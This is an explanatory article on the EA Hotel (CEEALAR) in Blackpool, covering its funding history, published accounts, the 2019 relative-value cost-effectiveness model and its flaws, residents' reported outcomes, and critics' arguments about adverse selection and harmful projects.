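# The debate over the cost-effectiveness and value of the EA Hotel (CEEALAR)

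## What the EA Hotel is and how it has been funded

The EA Hotel is a former guest house in Blackpool, a seaside resort in north-west England. People can live there free or cheaply while they work on projects meant to do a great deal of good. "EA" stands for effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good they can with their money or time. The hotel opened in 2018 and became a registered charity in 2020, under the name Centre for Enabling EA Learning and Research (CEEALAR). About 15 to 20 people live there at a time, and most of them now work on AI safety, the attempt to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm.

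CEEALAR spent £165,577 in the year to October 2024, a small sum by the standards of research funding. Most of what outsiders know about its finances comes from its own appeals for donations, which they can check mainly against the accounts it files with the charity regulator.

### The offer in 2018 and the terms today

Greg Colbourn, a 3D printing entrepreneur, bought the building in 2018 for £130,000. It had 17 bedrooms, a dining room, a lounge and a bar. That June he offered people in the EA movement up to two years there for free, with vegan meals, cleaning, laundry and a small allowance. He intended it for people who were teaching themselves a subject for later use, doing desk research, or starting a charity or company. Guests would pledge to work towards doing the most good they could, but would not have to write a detailed grant application. Colbourn thought he could do without one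 because he expected few people to want to live in Blackpool.

The location made the plan affordable. Colbourn estimated that property in declining northern towns might cost a tenth of what it did in London. A 7% yearly return on the purchase price, spread over 17 rooms, comes to about £45 per room per month. With bills, food and the allowance added, he put the total at as little as £5,700 per person per year.

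Colbourn argued that, at so low a cost, a resident only had to produce more value in a year than £5,700 would if given to the most effective charity (plus whatever the resident would otherwise have achieved). This argument relies on expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a resident has a one-in-a-hundred chance of producing work worth £1 million and will otherwise produce nothing. The expected value is £10,000, so the resident meets Colbourn's standard, even though 99 in every 100 such residents will produce nothing. Funding many long shots in the hope that a few large successes will make up for the rest is called hits-based giving. Colbourn held that one major success would make the whole project worthwhile.

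He also expected some freeloaders, and suggested a three-month probation and a one-page progress report every quarter. The terms have since become much stricter. As of April 2026, CEEALAR was offering a first stay of up to six weeks, with extensions of up to three months at a time and a limit of a year. Residents, whom CEEALAR also calls grantees, pay between nothing and £900 a month for room and food, depending on what they can afford. Some also get a stipend if they need one. Residents take turns cooking the communal dinner and must fill in a survey when they leave. "Patrons" pay £30 a night or more, which subsidises the residents.

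Applicants still need no credentials, but they must have a project relevant to reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably final) and be able to work without much supervision. Under an earlier version of the terms, CEEALAR's managers, advisers and trustees assessed each project, and the community health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), one of the movement's central organisations, helped vet the applicants.

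Under the same terms, the hotel asked for applicants who believed a stay would have a significant counterfactual impact on them, meaning the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the hotel. If a resident writes an excellent paper in Blackpool but would have written the same paper in a parent's spare room, the hotel's counterfactual impact is close to zero.

Estimates of the cost per resident depend on which expenses are included. In late 2023, CEEALAR calculated £625 a month by dividing monthly running costs of £12,500 by an average of 20 residents. In March 2025, its website still gave a figure of under £1,100 a month, including a modest stipend. By either estimate, a resident at the top of the sliding scale now pays most or all of the cost of their stay, whereas board was free in 2018.

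### Funding from 2018 to 2024

Colbourn paid for the first year himself. The hotel began asking the public for money at the end of December 2018, according to the list of posts under the EA Forum's *Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research* entry. In March 2019 it published a model of its own expected value as part of the campaign.

By October 2019 the hotel had almost run out of money. In an appeal for donations, the EA Hotel (2019) reported costs of about £5,700 a month over the previous five months, compared with the £5,000 it had planned. Colbourn warned that he would probably have to tell residents to start paying rent or leave from 1 December. He feared that each departure would raise the cost per head for those who stayed and so drive more of them out. Within eleven days donors gave about £9,500, and residents made about £4,000 in backdated payments. That left the hotel with enough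 money for roughly three months.

Institutional funders were harder to persuade. EA Grants, a CEA programme, declined to cover the hotel's general costs, and its evaluator, Nicole Ross, publicly explained why, with Colbourn's encouragement. She was concerned about the hotel's management, including its choice of guests and projects. She also worried about conflict among people living together and about the hotel's handling of a staffing problem and of the press. A colleague at CEA added that most applicants get no grant and that the refusal was not a sign that the hotel had done something unusually bad. A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, another EA grantmaker, had expressed reservations some months earlier.

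Colbourn had meanwhile bought the derelict hotel next door at auction for £47,000. When a forum reader questioned the timing, he replied that he had used his own money, not the hotel's, but admitted that he had probably been "a little over-optimistic" about funding when he bought it. By 2025 the centre had expanded into the building and, by CEEALAR's count, increased its capacity by 70%.

The EA Hotel renamed itself CEEALAR in January 2020, while it was applying for charitable status. It explained that the word "hotel" sounded too commercial and that the new name described what the place did. Readers of the announcement mostly disliked the new name. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, registered the centre on 3 June 2020. Its first charitable object is to advance education, learning and research by giving free or subsidised accommodation to people engaged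 in them. The new status narrowed the offer slightly, because CEEALAR would no longer subsidise people "earning to give" (taking well-paid work in order to donate the proceeds).

Registration also obliged the centre to publish accounts. These are the Charity Commission's figures, in thousands of pounds:

| Period ending 31 October | Income | Spending | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 214.2 | 211.6 | +2.6 |
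| 2022 | 154.7 | 132.8 | +21.9 |
| 2023 | 184.5 | 196.2 | −11.7 |
| 2024 | 284.5 | 165.6 | +118.9 |

The first row may cover up to seventeen months, since the charity registered in June 2020 and the register lists no earlier accounts. CEEALAR spent about £706,000 in total over the four periods. An accountant examined the 2024 accounts and had no material concerns, though an independent examination is less thorough than an audit.

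Much of the hotel's income comes from a few large grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic fund concerned with humanity's long-term prospects, had given over $80,000 by June 2022. In 2019 the hotel hoped that within two to five years former residents could sustain it by donating more than their stays had cost, but this has not happened. Guests and former residents supplied about 7.4% of CEEALAR's funding in 2023, so its survival has depended on whether one or two foundations approved grants in a given year.

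In 2023, nearly all the funders rejected or deferred CEEALAR's applications. That November, with about four months of runway left, CEEALAR (2023) asked for donations, and Colbourn promised to match up to £25,000 of them. The resulting £50,000 would have funded the hotel until the end of May, allowing one more round of grant applications. The appeal fell short of its target.

During the same year, CEEALAR rewrote its account of how it does good to focus on global catastrophic risks, which are worldwide dangers such as engineered pandemics or uncontrolled AI. More than 95% of recent applicants were already working on such risks, so the change reflected applicants' existing work at least as much as it redirected it. In February 2024, CEEALAR's *Applications open* extended this focus to admissions by inviting people with projects on these risks, whereas the 2018 offer had been open to almost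 any cause within effective altruism.

CEEALAR had just over a month of funding left when the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund made an emergency grant that kept it open to the end of 2024. The EA Infrastructure Fund, which pays for projects that support the effective altruism movement, then added a full year of funding, and CEEALAR's runway went from four months to about a year and a half. That autumn CEEALAR ran an AI safety season for up to 30 people, which it advertised in *AI Winter Season at EA Hotel*.

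CEEALAR's *Annual Report 2023/24* (2024) puts average occupancy by residents at 56% that year, against a target of 80%, which the trustees attributed partly to the shortage of funds. Heating and staff still have to be paid for when rooms are empty, so low occupancy raises the cost per resident when the centre has the least money to cover it. As a career goal, the trustees consider it appropriate if half of all residents go on to develop careers aimed at public benefit.

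### New leadership and the appeal of November 2025

Colbourn had run the hotel part-time and without pay since the beginning. In 2025 he stepped down as director but remained chair of the trustees. He wanted to spend more time on efforts to slow or stop the development of highly capable AI, which he had come to regard as the most urgent cause. Attila Ujvari took over in July as the first paid, full-time director. He had led healthcare and personnel teams in the US Army and later worked in operations, product management and start-up mentoring.

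At the end of August the trustees wrote that the charity was "in good shape", with its operating costs covered to the middle of 2026. Less than three months later, CEEALAR (2025) told potential donors that it had only about four months left, enough to last until March. Higher spending may explain the difference. The centre spent about £13,800 a month in 2023/24, while its stated budget for 2026 is £270,000, or £22,500 a month. Cash that would last seven months at the old rate, from the end of November to the end of June, would last a little over four at the new one. This is a reconstruction from the published figures, not CEEALAR's own explanation, but if it is right, the money was running out faster partly because the charity's plans had grown.

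The most pressing item was the roof, which dated from the nineteenth century and was at risk of collapse. CEEALAR asked for £30,000 to repair it. The figures for its larger request are inconsistent. CEEALAR gave its full budget for 2026 as £270,000 and its funding gap as £330,000, and described the gap as about 90% of the budget. A funding gap cannot exceed the budget, and if £330,000 were 90% of the budget, the budget would be about £367,000. Perhaps the higher figure included the roof or a reserve. *CEEALAR (EA Hotel) Needs a New Roof* (Colbourn, 2025) repeated the same numbers on Manifund, a crowdfunding site for charitable projects. Donors could not have told from either version how much the centre needed to get through the year.

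The budget would change what CEEALAR does as well as expand it. CEEALAR planned a three-month AI safety fellowship for 10 to 15 people, two hackathons of a week or two each, more mentoring, and a system for tracking what residents do after they leave. It asked readers whether to favour structured programmes or open-ended stays, and several warned against giving up the latter. CEEALAR replied that it would keep both, but that "We subsidize housing for self-directed people" was a vague thing to ask a funder to pay for, whereas a fellowship with tracked outcomes was concrete. Demand for places had recovered, with 66 residents in 2025 by the time of the appeal, up 36% on the year before. That implies about 49 in 2024, down from 60 in 2023.

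It is unclear how much the appeal raised in total, whether the roof was repaired, or whether the fellowship ran. The Manifund page showed $3,226 towards a goal of $150,000, and some of that came from donors in earlier rounds. The centre does seem to have stayed open beyond the four months. It was still inviting applications in April 2026, and in May a listing titled *Grantee Residency* on the movement's main website advertised places on the same terms. In June the charity was still on the Charity Commission's register, with Colbourn as chair. Web pages and register entries can remain after the activity they describe has ended, so they are weaker evidence than accounts, but together they suggest that the centre received more money.

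Supporters think the hotel finds capable people whom other funders miss because they lack a track record, and that it is cheap enough for a few successes to justify the money spent on all the failures. Sceptics doubt that cheap room and board in Blackpool attracts the people most likely to succeed, or that a stay changes much about what guests do afterwards. Some also think that having colleagues live together, far from the movement's other centres, carries risks that aren't reflected in the low price.

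## The case for the hotel and its cost-effectiveness estimates

Supporters of the hotel argue that grantmakers assessing many applications from strangers have to rely on what is on paper, such as degrees, publications and previous jobs. In a November 2019 pitch to donors, the EA Hotel argued that the movement had many clever and motivated members without visible achievements and was underusing them. CEEALAR made much the same argument in its 2025 appeal, citing founders of projects too young for institutional funders, career changers with talent but no credentials in their new field, and researchers whose ideas fit no existing category. It suspected that many such people never apply for a grant because they expect a refusal.

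Small grants are also a nuisance to make, since even an application for a few thousand pounds takes time to write and assess. Around the time of CEEALAR's failed 2023 appeal, a former guest who works on AI alignment argued that a grantmaker who funds the hotel is in effect paying it to do this work, which turns one large grant into many small bets on individuals.

CEEALAR estimated in its 2022 update that it could support six to ten unproven people for about the cost of one established EA worker. It prefers applicants who don't yet have many opportunities, because it thinks someone who could already earn a living in the field would gain less from a stay. Staff see residents work every day, first stays are short, and anyone who wants to extend has to show evidence of progress, so CEEALAR can stop supporting unproductive residents early. This case assumes that the people other funders miss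 are able enough to be worth finding, which sceptics doubt.

### The 2019 model

In March 2019 the EA Hotel tried to estimate its cost-effectiveness. Toon Alfrink developed the method and Colbourn edited the write-up. The residents' projects covered so many causes that Alfrink did not try to measure their benefits in a common unit such as years of healthy life. The model only compares supporting residents at the hotel with giving the same money to another EA organisation that is short of funds and will spend it on an extra employee. Relative value (rV) is the good that a pound does at the hotel divided by the good it does when it pays for the new hire. If rV is above 1, a donation does more good at the hotel.

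rV = (cost of a hire ÷ cost of a resident) × (resident's value − resident's counterfactual value) ÷ (hire's value − hire's counterfactual value)

The cost ratio is the number of residents a donor could support for the cost of one employee. The subtractions convert each person's value into counterfactual impact. For example, an employee whose next-best job is nearly as useful adds little by taking this one.

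Alfrink modelled the value of a person's work as the quality of their project and judgement (W), multiplied by their productive hours (P) and the logarithm of the size of their professional network (S). The ratios rW, rP and rN are a resident's figures divided by a hire's.

To estimate rW, a donor imagines the resident in ordinary circumstances, with a home to run, a normal office and an average set of contacts, and asks how much good the project would do compared with the work of the extra employee. Alfrink called this "perhaps the crux of the whole EV calculation" but left it to the donor's intuition, saying only that rW obviously lay between 0.01 and 100, a 10,000-fold range, unless the project was harmful. Alfrink also mistakenly told donors to divide the employee's impact by the resident's, which gives the reciprocal of rW.

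For residents who are still studying, Alfrink suggested reducing rW by 10% for each year before their useful work begins, or by 20% if the donor thinks the work is urgent. A resident two years away from useful work would keep 81% of their rW at the lower rate and 64% at the higher.

Residents estimated that they worked an average of 40 productive hours a week at the hotel and would have worked 29 otherwise. Alfrink did not also apply the 29-hour figure to the employee, because EA organisations select staff for diligence and a good office probably makes people more productive than working from home.

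Alfrink estimated the value of networking with a variant of Metcalfe's law, a rule of thumb about how networks gain value as they grow. In this version, a network of n people is worth n × log n, so each member's share grows as log n. Residents reported that a stay added an average of 20.6 people to their professional network, meaning people who know roughly what the resident works on and vice versa. These contacts make little difference to the result because the logarithm grows slowly. Going from 30 contacts to about 51 raises the estimated value of someone's work by 15%, and going from 100 to about 121 raises it by 4%.

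Speed matters much more. On average, residents reported that they could do 2.2 times as much work at the hotel. Alfrink warned that this number fitted the model badly because some residents compared their stay with paying their own way, while others included the benefit of switching to different work, but used it anyway to estimate what residents would have done without the hotel. The model already counts a switch to better work through W, so using 2.2 may count part of that benefit twice. Based on the hours, the gain may be smaller, at 40 ÷ 29, or about 1.4 times.

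The last input is the quality of the work residents would otherwise have done. Fifteen of the twenty would have done the same work while supporting themselves with part-time jobs, so Alfrink rated their alternative as equal in quality to their actual work (1). Three would have had ordinary jobs outside EA (0.1 each), and one would have kept looking for opportunities within the movement (0.5). The remaining resident would have continued research on making AI more capable, which Alfrink counted as harmful (−1). Alfrink guessed an average of 5/6, or 0.83, from these values.

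They actually average 0.74. Counting the AI researcher as +1 gives 0.84, so a dropped minus sign may explain the difference. The mistake understates the hotel's benefit, because a lower average means residents would have done less good elsewhere. But the corrected figure depends heavily on that researcher, whose change of direction accounts for almost two-fifths of the total gain in quality across the twenty residents.

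### What the model implies

The post ended without a value for rV. Alfrink and Colbourn promised a Part 2 with an online calculator and a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges. In October 2019 the EA Hotel (2019) still listed Part 2 as a future post. One reader, who claimed they could fund the hotel for more than a year, did not want to work through the algebra and asked for a plain estimate of what a donation would achieve. Colbourn replied that he had left the estimate until last because he wanted to do it thoroughly and had more urgent things to do. He added that any estimate would be fuzzy and perhaps not something to rely on too heavily.

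Part 2 seems never to have appeared. The hotel had planned it as the ninth post in its fundraising series, but the ninth post was a list of residents' outputs, and the index of earlier posts included only Part 1 (CEEALAR, 2020).

The published inputs allow a rough, illustrative calculation, though the hotel did not report this result itself. Suppose a resident costs £6,000 a year and a hire costs £60,000. The £60,000 figure comes from *$100 Prize to Best Argument Against Donating to the EA Hotel*, a 2019 forum contest whose organiser admitted to making it up. Suppose also that residents and hires have equal hours and networks, leaving aside the contacts that residents gain.

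If the hire's work is worth 1, the resident's is worth rW. Without the hotel, the resident would have produced work of 5/6 the quality at 1/2.2 the speed, worth 0.38 × rW, so the stay adds 0.62 × rW. If the hire's next-best work is worth half as much as the job, hiring adds 0.5. The donor can support ten residents for each hire, so rV is 10 × 0.62 × rW ÷ 0.5, or about 12.4 × rW. The hotel is the better choice if rW exceeds 0.08, which means the average resident's project must be only about a twelfth as valuable as the hire's work.

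More cautious inputs raise the threshold to 0.25. With a speed-up of 40/29 and a hire who would otherwise achieve nothing, rV is about 4 × rW.

The cost input has also changed a great deal. The 2019 figure of under £6,000 is reasonably consistent with CEEALAR's accounts of its first 29 months, which give £170,200 for 11,800 person-days, or about £5,300 per person-year. Colbourn's notional return on the building would add roughly £540. The 2026 budget is much higher, at £270,000 for a centre that CEEALAR says houses 15 to 20 residents.

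| Cost figure | Per resident-year | rW needed, favourable inputs | rW needed, cautious inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 model | £6,000 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Late 2023, £625 a month | £7,500 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 2026 budget, 20 residents | £13,500 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| 2026 budget, 15 residents | £18,000 | 0.24 | 0.76 |

The last two rows probably overstate the cost of a place, because the 2026 budget also pays for the planned new programmes. Residents' contributions also reduce the share that donors pay. Hiring costs have changed too. If a hire now costs £80,000, the cautious threshold at £13,500 falls from 0.57 to 0.43. Even so, the hotel's price advantage has shrunk. In 2019 a donor using cautious inputs could think residents were a quarter as good as professional staff and still prefer the hotel. With the same inputs today, the donor has to think they are at least roughly half as good, and most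 of the people CEEALAR looks for could not get those jobs yet.

### Would residents have done the same work anyway?

A commenter in the *$100 Prize to Best Argument Against Donating to the EA Hotel* thread argued that most residents had cheaper ways to do the same thing. They could live with parents or friends for free, in which case the hotel was spending the community's money unnecessarily, or they could rent somewhere cheap. The commenter had heard of a room in Berkeley, California, for $500 a month, and thought a tenant could cover costs like that by doing paid work a quarter of the time.

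Someone with three-quarters of their time left for EA work would speed up by a factor of only about 1.33 on moving to Blackpool. That is close to the 1.4 implied by residents' own estimates of their hours, so the cautious inputs above roughly allow for it. The option of living with family weakens the case more. If a stay did not speed anyone up, the hotel would add value only through the five residents who changed what they worked on, and with the other inputs kept cautious, rW would have to exceed 0.6 even at £6,000 a year.

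Colbourn answered that people would do the same work without the hotel, but much more slowly, or while using up their savings faster than the hotel would spend money on them. He also thought that a cheap room elsewhere would not provide the feedback and company of twenty colleagues. He was willing in principle to cover living costs elsewhere if they were no higher than in Blackpool, though nobody had accepted this offer.

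The case studies that the EA Hotel gave donors partly support his view. Linda Linsefors, an AI safety researcher who had lost motivation after going home to Sweden from an internship, thought she would have continued at about 30% of the pace she managed at the hotel. A resident teaching himself machine learning listed living with his parents as one alternative, and expected that his plans would have taken at least two years longer without the hotel. But Max Carpendale, who studied whether invertebrates can suffer, did not think the hotel had made him more productive. He said it had made his savings last longer, and estimated a 75% chance that he would have missed out on his job at the charity Animal Ethics without it.

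The commenter proposed a better test, which was to find out what rejected applicants did next. They would be an imperfect comparison group, because the hotel presumably turned down the weaker candidates. Still, a record of their work would show what people who want to come to Blackpool do when they can't. CEEALAR doesn't seem to have published one.

Another objection came from a CEA employee, who commented on the EA Hotel model that hours differ enormously in value. Some of this person's hours at CEA had been life-changing, while others were spent editing Facebook posts. An office may produce more of the valuable hours, because a colleague can suggest in a minute an idea that would have taken days to reach alone. The hotel replied that W could account for the difference, or that a later version could add a factor for depth. Using W for this makes the result depend even more on W, which nobody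 had measured.

Readers also found the model hard to follow. One with a mathematics degree asked for a non-technical summary, which the hotel promised to include in Part 2. Colbourn said the maths was less frightening than it looked and only spelled out what people weigh by intuition. He also thought a model often needs adjusting or throwing out when its answer is far from the intuitive one. Using the model that way tests whether a person's reasoning is consistent, but provides little independent evidence about the hotel.

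A more basic weakness of the survey figures is that they all come from residents, who were living at the hotel free or cheaply. The hotel was running out of money, and residents knew their answers would help it raise more. It also required regular reports of counterfactual value from anyone staying longer. Residents may have answered honestly, but those who wanted to stay had a reason to report a large effect. Even honest residents had to guess how a year elsewhere would have gone.

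### What residents have produced

The hotel also published lists of finished work. In the first list, it warned that output per dollar could mislead, since sending a member of the movement to prison would cost nothing and so score even better. It suggested looking at output per person-day.

By October 2020, CEEALAR had counted 102 posts on three forums, five published papers, five jobs and three internships at EA organisations, and two PhD places, along with courses and events. Across 11,800 person-days, that is about three posts per person-year and one paper every six or seven person-years. CEEALAR gave no figure for comparable people elsewhere, and many residents had come to study rather than to publish.

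The lists also give the probability that each output would have happened without the hotel. CEEALAR put this at 70% for a paper in *Clinical Infectious Diseases* on deliberately infecting volunteers to speed up vaccine trials. It rated most of the work of Convergence, a group that researches existential risk, at 80% to 99%. Many outputs were rated at 1%, including a long run of one resident's blog posts on education and reading lists. But a conference on AI strategy was also rated at 1%, and in the previous year's list the EA Hotel (2019) gave 15% for a paper on AI systems that tamper with their own reward signals.

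Even a low rating indicates only that the particular piece of work would not exist without the hotel. The hotel acknowledged that the resident might have done something equally good or better instead.

A stay at the hotel can raise a project's output without leading to much, as happened with RAISE, a charity that was developing a course on AI safety. After moving in, RAISE grew from the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff to 4.3, and its production went up fourfold. It later closed after consulting the Long-Term Future Fund. The hotel considered the eight extra months a worthwhile experiment because the team learned more than it would have by simply running out of money.

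### Surveys and claimed successes since 2023

In 2023 CEEALAR surveyed its former residents and reported that 80% of respondents were working in EA, most of them on AI safety. It published neither the number of respondents nor the wording of the questions. It ran the survey while setting up an alumni network, and people who had drifted away from EA were probably less likely to reply. If half the alumni answered and none of the others worked in EA, the true share would be 40%. The survey also had no comparison group. Most people who apply to live in Blackpool to work on an EA project already want an EA career, so many would presumably have found one without the hotel.

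In its 2025 appeal, CEEALAR reported a 106% increase in productivity "vs. the counterfactual" and said that 89% of respondents rated it as more impactful than EA Global, the movement's main conference series. It did not say how many of that year's 66 residents had answered or what it had asked them. If the figures come from the compulsory leaving survey, few residents will be missing from them, but those who answered may still have been tempted to be generous to their hosts.

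A 106% increase is a factor of 2.06, close to the 2019 figure of 2.2. The agreement might mean that the effect is real and stable, or equally that people who enjoyed their stay tend to say it doubled their output. The comparison with EA Global is weaker still, because a conference lasts a few days and a stay lasts weeks or months. A resident could truthfully rate the stay higher even if it did less good per day or per pound.

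Donors may learn more from individual cases than from averages when a project relies on a few large successes. When a reader of the 2025 appeal asked for an example, CEEALAR named ML4Good, which runs short intensive courses for people moving into AI safety. The organisers of its British branch met at the hotel and ran the project with the hotel's support. One of them later co-founded ML4Good as an independent organisation, which by late 2025 had an 18-month grant to run 18 courses. CEEALAR (2024) noted that the hotel also became a venue for ML4Good. This is the strongest of the claimed successes, because other people were paying for the work to continue on a large scale. But the programme began in France, and it is unknown how it would have developed without the hotel. CEEALAR itself claims only that ML4Good was "plausibly" its largest counterfactual impact.

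Linsefors made a similar claim in a testimonial, saying that AI Safety Support, an organisation that grew out of the events she began running at the hotel, probably would not have existed otherwise. On CEEALAR's *Our Alumni* page, a resident called Onicah says that Charity Entrepreneurship, a programme that helps people start charities, rejected her, but that she got through all the recruitment stages when she reapplied after a six-month stay. Former residents choose whether to appear on that page, so it will tend to leave out people whose stays led nowhere. On hits-based reasoning, those stays matter only for the money they cost, but the successes have to be valuable enough to cover that cost. By October 2024 the project had spent somewhat over £800,000, not counting the building.

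There seems to be no independent evaluation of the hotel's results. The closest is Nicole Ross's explanation of why EA Grants turned the hotel down in 2019, in which she discussed management and risk but did not try to measure what residents had achieved. In 2025 CEEALAR said it would follow up with residents 6, 12 and 24 months after they left and calculate a cost per outcome that donors could compare with other programmes. It does not appear to have published any of these results in 2026. A resident who left in January 2026 would be due for the 24-month follow-up in January 2028.

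## The case against: who comes, and what living there does

Critics have worried mainly about the people the hotel attracts. Most of the published criticism dates from 2018 and 2019, when the hotel was new and donors were deciding whether to support it.

### Adverse selection

Jonas Vollmer of the Effective Altruism Foundation responded to Colbourn's 2018 announcement by arguing that the hotel might fill up with people whom universities and donors had not accepted. He reasoned that students would mostly be at universities elsewhere, and that anyone starting a promising project could probably find an EA donor who would gladly pay for them to live in London, Oxford or the San Francisco Bay Area, where they would meet more useful people. This problem is called adverse selection: an easy source of support tends to attract people whom other funders have turned down for good reason.

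The hotel's first long-term resident answered that, by this logic, nobody should ever fund a project that someone else had rejected. The resident had never applied for money elsewhere, and was teaching themselves machine learning, which they didn't expect any funder to pay for. They also doubted that rejections were very informative, because EA Grants had picked 33 projects out of 722 and they were sceptical that it could reliably tell which were best. Vollmer guessed that perhaps half of those applicants barely knew the movement. He thought that if funders were being too strict, they could fund more of the projects they had rejected.

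Colbourn conceded that the work might be lower quality, but argued that the low cost could still make it better value per pound. Vollmer replied that the movement lacked talent more than money. He would rather get $100,000 worth of impact for $25,000 than $50,000 worth for $4,000. The cheaper option produces much more impact per dollar, but the more expensive one leaves more good after costs, $75,000 against $46,000. This reasoning works when one person must choose between Blackpool and a big city, but fails if a donor can find six people at $4,000 each, who together would produce $300,000 worth of impact for about the same total cost as the $25,000 option.

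*Why is the EA Hotel having trouble fundraising?* (Griffes 2019) cites an anonymous commenter who put the worry more bluntly. Most residents described their work as "self-study", usually of AI, and the commenter said the traditional word for this was "unemployed". The hotel seemed to have admitted almost anyone familiar with effective altruism, including people working on a mobile game and a novel about AI alignment.

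Colbourn replied that he would raise or lower the bar for entry depending on how many rooms were free. With the building about three-quarters full, another resident cost only around £4,000 a year. A trustee defended the novel by noting that a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had done much to shape the movement. The trustee also expected projects to improve as more people applied, as had happened at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, which in its early days had advised the trustee in a pub. Competition for rooms was slow to develop, since residents still filled little more than half of the available space in 2023/24.

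Selection continues after people arrive. In a comment on Scott Alexander's *Practically-A-Book Review* (2018), a friendly blog post about the hotel, a reader described living in a communal house of similar size. The best housemates soon found new opportunities and left, while the others stayed as long as they could. The reader added that managers of such places intend to be strict about when people leave but tend to relent for very human reasons.

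Weak residents could come to fill most of the building if they stay longer than strong ones. Suppose, for example, that one strong and one weak resident arrive each month, and the strong one leaves after three months while the weak one stays for twelve. After a year, the building houses three strong residents and twelve weak ones. If the managers instead send the weak ones home after six weeks, only a third of residents are weak on average. CEEALAR's current limits on stays address this problem much better than the two years it offered in 2018, provided that staff enforce them.

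### Ability, commitment and the $100 contest

In 2019 a forum user called Grue_Slinky, who had booked a stay at the hotel, offered $100 for the best argument against donating to it. Readers would choose the winner by voting over one week. Grue_Slinky was puzzled that a project so popular on the forum raised so little money, and suspected that its fans were mostly prospective residents, who by definition had little to give.

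The *$100 Prize to Best Argument Against Donating to the EA Hotel* post quoted an earlier critic who thought eight months was too short a time to judge the hotel by its meagre output. Few PhD students, the critic said, would want outsiders to judge their first six months. But without results, the critic had no reason to abandon a prior belief that work in effective altruism is very hard, even for highly motivated people. The critic was therefore more interested in signs of exceptional ability than of exceptional commitment, and doubted that finding out who was right justified a six-figure sum.

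The organiser reduced the disagreement to one number, the chance that a committed person who can't get an EA job is as competent as someone who can. In the organiser's made-up example, a donor could support ten residents for the price of one employee at an EA organisation. If the chance is above 10%, ten such residents will on average include more than one who is as competent as the employee, and the hotel is the better choice as long as the others do no harm. If it is far below 10%, the donor should pay for the employee. The organiser thought the chance was high enough, because EA organisations turn away many competent applicants.

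Peter McCluskey won with 33 votes, against 21 for the runners-up. He was moderately confident that one well-vetted researcher was a better choice than ten people chosen at random. When he started investing in start-ups, he backed anyone with a good idea, and this worked poorly. He now looked for unusual competence in founders, though he admitted having little reason to think he was good at spotting it. He expected the top 5% of early-stage charities to be worth more than ten times the average.

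That figure fits the organiser's numbers. If the top 5% of people are worth exactly ten times the average, they account for half of all the value, and everyone else is worth about 0.53 times the average.

| What £60,000 buys | Total value |
|---|---|
| One hire from the top 5% | 10 |
| Ten residents of average quality | 10 |
| Ten residents drawn only from the other 95% | 5.3 |

On these assumptions, the hotel breaks even if its residents are average and falls far short if it misses the best people. McCluskey did not make this calculation, but he worried that the hotel would miss the best people. He could imagine it attracting better people than a random draw would, but he could just as easily imagine it selecting people "who aren't good enough to belong at a top EA organization." At the cost implied by CEEALAR's 2026 budget, £60,000 pays for about 4.4 residents instead of ten, so residents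 would need to be more than twice as good as average for the hotel to break even.

McCluskey saw the emphasis on cheap rent as a bad sign, because the people whose judgement he most respected treated rent as a minor matter. A reader who worked at Founders Pledge, a charity in London, doubted that any colleague would agree. Others objected that famous researchers can ignore rent because they are already established, and that Y Combinator, a start-up investor, succeeds by making small investments in many young companies. McCluskey replied that Y Combinator still turns down many plausible ideas. He said he wasn't insisting on credentials, and that he had supported a longevity prize from 2003, when its founder had almost none.

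Supporters argued that having to move to Blackpool acts as a filter, since few people would do it unless they were committed. The organiser called this a modest advantage. Willingness to move is better evidence that someone isn't a freeloader than that they have the ability one critic wanted to see demonstrated, and the filter also favours people with few ties elsewhere. In its 2025 appeal, CEEALAR told a commenter that it wanted to raise living standards to attract people used to more comfort. This suggests the new managers think hardship deters some of the people they want.

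Colbourn, the hotel's founder, rejected a suggestion that the first residents were weak because they had faced little competition for rooms. He thought joining early took a pioneering spirit, and said that people he had been unsure about had pleasantly surprised him more than once. But he was judging people he had admitted himself, and outsiders had no good way to check his judgement. Toon Alfrink, who then managed the hotel, acknowledged that it had no standard measure of progress for residents studying AI.

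Two other entries assumed that the hotel might fail in ways that affected other projects. A hotel staff member thought the best case against it was that effective altruism needs to win over academics, who judge a movement by the average quality of its organisations, and that even a cost-effective hotel could lower that average. A reader suggested removing "EA" from the name, but the 2020 renaming kept it. A donor to the hotel worried that if such an unselective place failed, nobody would fund a better, more selective version.

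### Projects that do harm

The arithmetic above counts an unsuccessful resident's work as zero, but some projects do damage. Vollmer argued in 2018 that the first bad project in a field can do more harm than an additional good one does good. His example was a first political protest for AI regulation, which he thought might do more harm than a thoughtful AI policy project could prevent. A related problem is the unilateralist's curse. When many people could each launch a project, the most optimistic of them may go ahead even if most of them judge it harmful, and a funder of last resort is especially likely to receive that person's application.

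The contest organiser thought the hotel reduced this danger, because people often miss the pitfalls of an unfamiliar field but understand them once someone points them out. The organiser was therefore more worried about a very able person working alone than about a less able one surrounded by colleagues. This argument depends on residents being willing to criticise each other and having different blind spots. Another commenter pointed out that a small allowance and a remote location limit how much trouble anyone can cause.

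Some readers wanted a ban on projects that are hard to reverse, such as political campaigns and publicity. Others replied that almost everything is irreversible to some degree, including a £10 donation. People in the movement also disagree about what is harmful. Colbourn's later cause, slowing or stopping AI development, is close to what Vollmer's imagined protesters wanted.

### Oliver Habryka's feedback

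The most detailed outside assessment came from Oliver Habryka, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, around April 2019. He had written it for Colbourn as feedback on a grant application and published it with Colbourn's permission.

Habryka liked the project for three reasons. He thought much of the movement's value came from risky projects and unconventional ideas, which people are more likely to try if they know that running out of money won't be a disaster. The hotel could be a cheap safety net even for those who never used it. He also wanted to reward Colbourn for acting on a long-standing wish for a cheap EA hub, and thought the movement should reimburse reasonable attempts like this even when they fail. Finally, he expected the sacrifice of moving to Blackpool to produce an unusually dedicated group whose members would make each other much more effective.

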